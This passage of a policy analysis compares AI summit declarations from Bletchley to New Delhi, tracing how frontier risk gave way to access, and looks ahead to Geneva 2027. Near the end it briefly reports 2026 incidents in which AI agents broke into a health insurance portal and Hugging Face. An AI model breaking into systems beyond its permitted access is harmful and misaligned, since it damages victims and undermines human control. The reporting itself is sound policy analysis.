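| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 6 | 61 countries, plus organisations |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farm-development fund |

The counts are a rough measure. The six for Paris include "safe" as well as "safety", and one of them is in the official name of the Bletchley summit. The Seoul figure leaves out the ministers' statement, which covers severe risks more fully. Some of the fall may also reflect a change of vocabulary. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies still test models for dangerous abilities.

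The New Delhi declaration does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it does not cover these dangers under another name. Governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but did not specify what these were aspects of. They then recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation. Security in AI systems normally means protecting a system from intruders, which is useful but different from protecting a port or a hospital from an attacker who has a frontier model.

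The clauses on access open the declaration, ahead of security, and are longer and more definite. Governments recognised the importance of improving "the affordability of and access to AI resources" so that all countries can develop, adopt and deploy AI. They called affordable internet connections a precondition and said cheap, energy-efficient systems could widen access.

The New Delhi declaration puts access first and gives it the most space, but by the tests applied to Bletchley and Seoul, its access clauses are weak too. Governments "recognise" needs and "take note" of initiatives, which commits them to nothing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and no clause includes a date or a sum of money. The declaration does not mention computing power or data, two of the things that Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, had said India lacked. Because the access clause refers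 to "all countries", it gives Malawi no more claim to help than it gives Germany.

### Who signed, and why the counts differ

Published totals for both summits vary. For Paris, the French government's list has 61 countries, while the Canadian copy has 58 plus the EU and the African Union Commission. For New Delhi, Singh and colleagues' table gives 92 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, but the official list's 92 entries include the EU and the fund. Other totals date from when governments were still joining.

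The lists also only partly support the idea that the New Delhi declaration represented the developing world. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with seven on the Canadian list for Paris. But Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, and South Africa, its largest economy, are only on the Paris list, although Nigeria had co-chaired the New Delhi working group on inclusion. Their absence need not mean disapproval, since a government may not have got round to signing.

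### Shared tools and a charter

Governments put most of the detail into side documents, so the two agendas might have met there.

The best candidate is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that "all can access and adapt to their contexts". A small ministry that cannot build its own tests could use these, so widening access would also improve safety. Singh and colleagues report that the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had proposed an AI *Safety* Commons, a global repository to help countries in the Global South test, evaluate and deploy AI. The Trusted AI Commons appears to be the same project under a new name. The declaration also changes "Safe" to "Secure" in its heading, "Secure and Trusted AI".

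The Commons is a linked provision in form, but it is much less clear whether it covers frontier risk, because a collection of benchmarks for hospital chatbots would fit its description. Governments only recognised its "development", and the declaration does not specify who will run it.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI covers only access. It is a voluntary framework for sharing basic AI resources and supporting local innovation "while respecting national laws". Export controls are national laws, so a supplier could endorse the charter and still refuse to ship chips. Even so, only 25 countries and international organisations had endorsed it by the end of April, compared with 92 for the declaration, according to Singh and colleagues.

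Another platform, the Global AI Impact Commons, collects examples of AI projects that have worked, with their costs, staffing and results. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms, which its developers are now trying out in African countries with similar legal systems. Carnegie India, the institute behind the collection by Singh and colleagues, helped build the platform. Two of its analysts want the platform to include failures as well, such as projects that harmed users or were shut down. A welfare ministry, for example, could learn more from a system that cut off benefits to the wrong people than from success stories.

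### What the companies pledged in New Delhi

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), they pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also pledged to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that their models serve poorly, especially in the Global South.

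The usage data could help developing countries track the slow disruption of work, on which they have little evidence. If a labour ministry in Manila saw foreign firms using AI for more and more customer calls, it would have some warning before the call centres closed. The data would have to show use by country and by task, however, because a global average would be almost useless to the ministry.

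The pledge on languages bears more directly on the dispute. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind and credits years of advocacy by researchers and campaigners. The paper also explains why the pledge might achieve little. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one set of AI tests. Many tests are translated from English and miss what local users need to know. India has many cases of tuberculosis, for example, but a health test written for Western patients may hardly mention the disease, and translating it into Hindi would not add the missing questions. The paper points to Samiksha as a better method. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who knew what words patients use and how long an answer they want.

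The pledge could link safety to access, depending on what the companies test. A company improves access by checking that its model answers questions about tuberculosis correctly in Hausa. It improves safety too if it also checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests in Hausa, as the safety institutes did for Kiswahili. Nolan says the pledge aims to make models "more reliable and accessible" outside English-speaking markets, which could cover both access and safety but suggests mainly access.

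The companies also have a commercial reason to keep this promise. A model that works in Hausa has more customers, and Anthropic disclosed at the summit that India had become its second-largest market. This makes the testing more likely, at least in languages whose speakers can pay. It gives companies less reason to publish bad results or let outsiders check them, both of which Bhatia and colleagues ask for. The published accounts also mention no deadline, whereas at Seoul the companies had nine months to publish their safety frameworks.

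Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said people at the summit had talked informally about child safety, national security and loss of control, more urgently than before, but complained that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". He is right about the outcome, but work begun at earlier summits continued elsewhere. The Seoul safety commitments still stand, and at least four of the New Delhi companies had signed them. The international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley came out shortly before the summit.

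### Why frontier risk left the text

The simplest explanation is that developing countries had their own priorities and got their way. This accounts well for what was added to the texts, since their ministers had asked for accessibility, affordability and skills since Bletchley.

Developing countries' demand for access does less to explain why frontier risk was dropped from the text. A sentence on catastrophic risk would have taken little space and would not have reduced their access. Nine low- and middle-income countries had endorsed a detailed passage on loss of control at Seoul, and none of the accounts by Singh and colleagues, Nolan or CEPA, a Washington think tank, mentions a poorer country that wanted such language removed. Most of the change had also happened by the Paris summit, which France hosted and India only co-chaired.

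France also wanted to attract investment and promote French AI companies, which gave it little reason to dwell on catastrophic risk. According to CEPA, the Paris summit became a contest over who could pay for computing power and get AI into industry. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, recalls that news coverage of the summit, which was meant to be about public-interest AI, centred on President Macron's boasts about France's leading AI companies.

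India's position was similar. The summit brought announcements of more than $200 billion in investment, led by the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply. A month earlier, the AI Now Institute had predicted that India would have to balance its wish to lead the Global South and stay independent against its reliance on American companies for infrastructure. India's AI guidelines tell regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes".

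India is also a developing country, so its interests as host are hard to separate from its wishes as a poorer state. Krishnan had said openly that the organisers were moving away from an emphasis on safety, but the government was not hostile to the subject. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, wrote a foreword to the International AI Safety Report 2026 that ties safety to inclusion. A similar sentence in the declaration would have linked the two agendas in the host's own words, but Singh and colleagues note that India did not push for the word "safety" to appear.

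The American position explains why a host might not push to include frontier risk. The RUSI commentary on Paris cites a newspaper report that Washington had demanded a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Existential or frontier risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
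| Environmental impact | A priority, with a planned energy observatory | Demand for energy and natural resources, with efficiency as the remedy |
| United Nations | Cited several times | Not mentioned |
| Human rights | Cited several times | Not mentioned |
| American endorsement | Refused | Given |

The United States refused to sign the French declaration, which met one of the three reported demands, but signed the Indian one, which met two and softened the other. Governments also added a reference to "respecting national sovereignty". At the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. A declaration that favoured access and created no oversight suited him, because a supplier can provide access simply by selling its products.

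Britain gave a different reason for refusing to sign at Paris, saying that the text was unclear on global governance and did too little on national security. Yet it later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on governance and does not mention national security. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions, although Britain did not give that as its reason.

The missing words were already absent from the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February, which had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", so nobody negotiated frontier risk out of the text in New Delhi itself. Nolan reports that the declaration appeared late on Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The clauses had not changed, so officials probably spent that day collecting endorsements. The draft is marked "revised", so the decision came earlier, and the document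 does not show who made it.

Industry had enough access to influence that decision. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), describes a summit at which companies set much of the tone. The phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" would suit any company that wants to avoid regulation. As at Bletchley, however, there is plenty of evidence that companies were close to the host but no evidence that they changed a clause.

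The best-supported explanation for the omission of frontier risk is that the United States opposed including it and the hosts wanted investment and signatures. CEPA likewise argues that the declaration won wide endorsement because it created no hard expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. Either cause might have been enough alone. India may well have left frontier risk out even if the American government had been more open to including it, and the United States would probably have resisted it under any host.

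### Access without protection from harm

The open letter before Bletchley complained that governments were ignoring people whom AI was already harming. In one respect New Delhi did worse on this than the earlier summits, though it might have been expected to answer the letter. Its declaration does not contain the terms fairness, bias or privacy, which the Bletchley signatories called "critically important". It also omits the word "remedy", which the Seoul ministers used, and the terms human rights and consumers, which appear in the Paris statement.

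Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, welcome the focus on access and local innovation but criticise the silence on human rights and the lack of any way to track whether governments and companies keep their promises. They warn that poorer countries may end up "renting Big Tech's models". The governments meeting in Paris had at least listed "avoiding market concentration" among their aims. In New Delhi, governments left the subject out, although the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, as Nolan notes.

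In India, building public digital systems did not by itself protect users or keep the profits in the country. The AI Now Institute points out that automated decisions in India's digital welfare systems have shut people out of benefits and other services, with little accountability. It also notes that two American-owned apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, dominate the country's open payments system, which the government had promoted as an alternative to large technology companies.

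Many people who might have raised these points were in New Delhi. Organisers recorded about 600,000 participants, compared with roughly 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, and the public could attend for the first time. But the organisers kept most of them away from the decisions. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society groups could not enter on the day that heads of state and company executives gathered for the prime minister's speech. Alanoca and Okolo add that the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

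These critics work for the groups that were shut out, so they are complaining about seats partly on their own behalf. Their reading of the text is correct and easy to check. If a rule had excluded an Indian widow from a pension before the summit, nothing in the declaration would help her get it back.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The two Swiss priorities for June 2027, prosperity for all and trustworthy use, appear to be set side by side. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, calls them "complementary", a word with the same weakness as the Seoul ministers' "inter-related". But the plan allows for changes.

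Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, described Switzerland's aims for the summit on 6 July at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Switzerland wants the summit to stress everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries. Speaking for about forty governments, Rösti also called for AI "firmly anchored" in human rights, and named arbitrary surveillance, misinformation and weakened institutions as threats. Present harms are therefore more likely to return to the text in Geneva than they were in New Delhi.

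The pressure to restore frontier risk comes mainly from the Swiss parliament. In October, members of all six groups in the lower house asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, as Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports. Their motions would require the government to seek internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on the models' capabilities and effects. These standards would be close to the thresholds that ministers had promised for Paris. The motions also call for an international network to provide shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification.

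By late November the government was ready to accept these motions, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, although it gave no reasons and the lower house still had to vote. It had opposed a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared some of that motion's aims (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). The government seems willing to work for standards but reluctant to commit to rules, which is consistent with Rösti's stated preference for minimal regulation. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backs the successful motions, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government has become keen on the subject after hesitating at first. He has an interest in saying so, but the decision to accept the motions supports his claim.

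None of the demands that cash.ch lists is about developing countries. On present plans, the government would bring access to the Geneva summit and parliament would bring frontier risk. Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could join the two by opening talks on an institution modelled on CERN, which would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to testing tools. Fabiola Gianotti, whom the government has put in charge of the summit, ran CERN for ten years.

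Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of government, to the 2027 summit in Geneva. This keeps costs down, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Ministers may negotiate more knowledgeably than presidents, but they have less power to promise money. Alanoca and Okolo point out that visas and Geneva's prices will keep some participants away unless they get help, and Hickok and colleagues fear that the attention New Delhi gave to poorer countries will fade.

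### Developing countries after the incidents of mid-2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health insurance portal, and in July others broke into the company Hugging Face. Both victims were in rich countries, but the incidents made it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, the way speakers in Paris had.

The clearest sign of a response from smaller states is the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which was not part of the summit series and ended in Barbados on 23 November. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called there for a common framework within a year, including independent tests of advanced models and a duty to report serious incidents across borders. Guterres also proposed a fund to build AI capacity,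 with a target of about $3 billion in first pledges. A paper from the UN's scientific panel stressed the value of testing in local languages.

Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an emergency switch, which she wanted to be a condition of purchase. The head of the French company Mistral had also talked about a switch at New Delhi, but he worried that a foreign supplier could turn a country's AI off. A small state has reason to want protection both from losing a system it depends on and from being unable to stop one that does damage.

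The Bridgetown meeting came closer to joining the risk and access agendas than any of the four summit texts, because the same leaders asked for testing, incident reports and money to build capacity. But it was weaker on commitment, since the final declaration was a political appeal from the hosts, named no donors for the fund and had no known backing from the United States or China.

It is also weak evidence of a change of mind. The World Bank classifies Barbados as a high-income country, although it is small and exposed like many poorer islands. Mottley's example of a hacked bank recalls the events of the summer, but it does not show that they changed her position. At the UN meeting that opened on 6 July, before the Hugging Face break-in became public, delegates from South Africa, Pakistan and Costa Rica had already asked for a say in safety standards. The incidents probably strengthened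 an existing demand.

The change is easier to see in France. The statement from Macron's summit left out frontier risk, but he has since convened a call on the dangers of the most advanced models. Participants agreed to improve independent testing, share warnings of serious incidents and hold developers responsible, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. The prime ministers of Britain, Canada and Japan took part, along with the American treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Sierra Leone was the only low- or middle-income country that the French president's office named.
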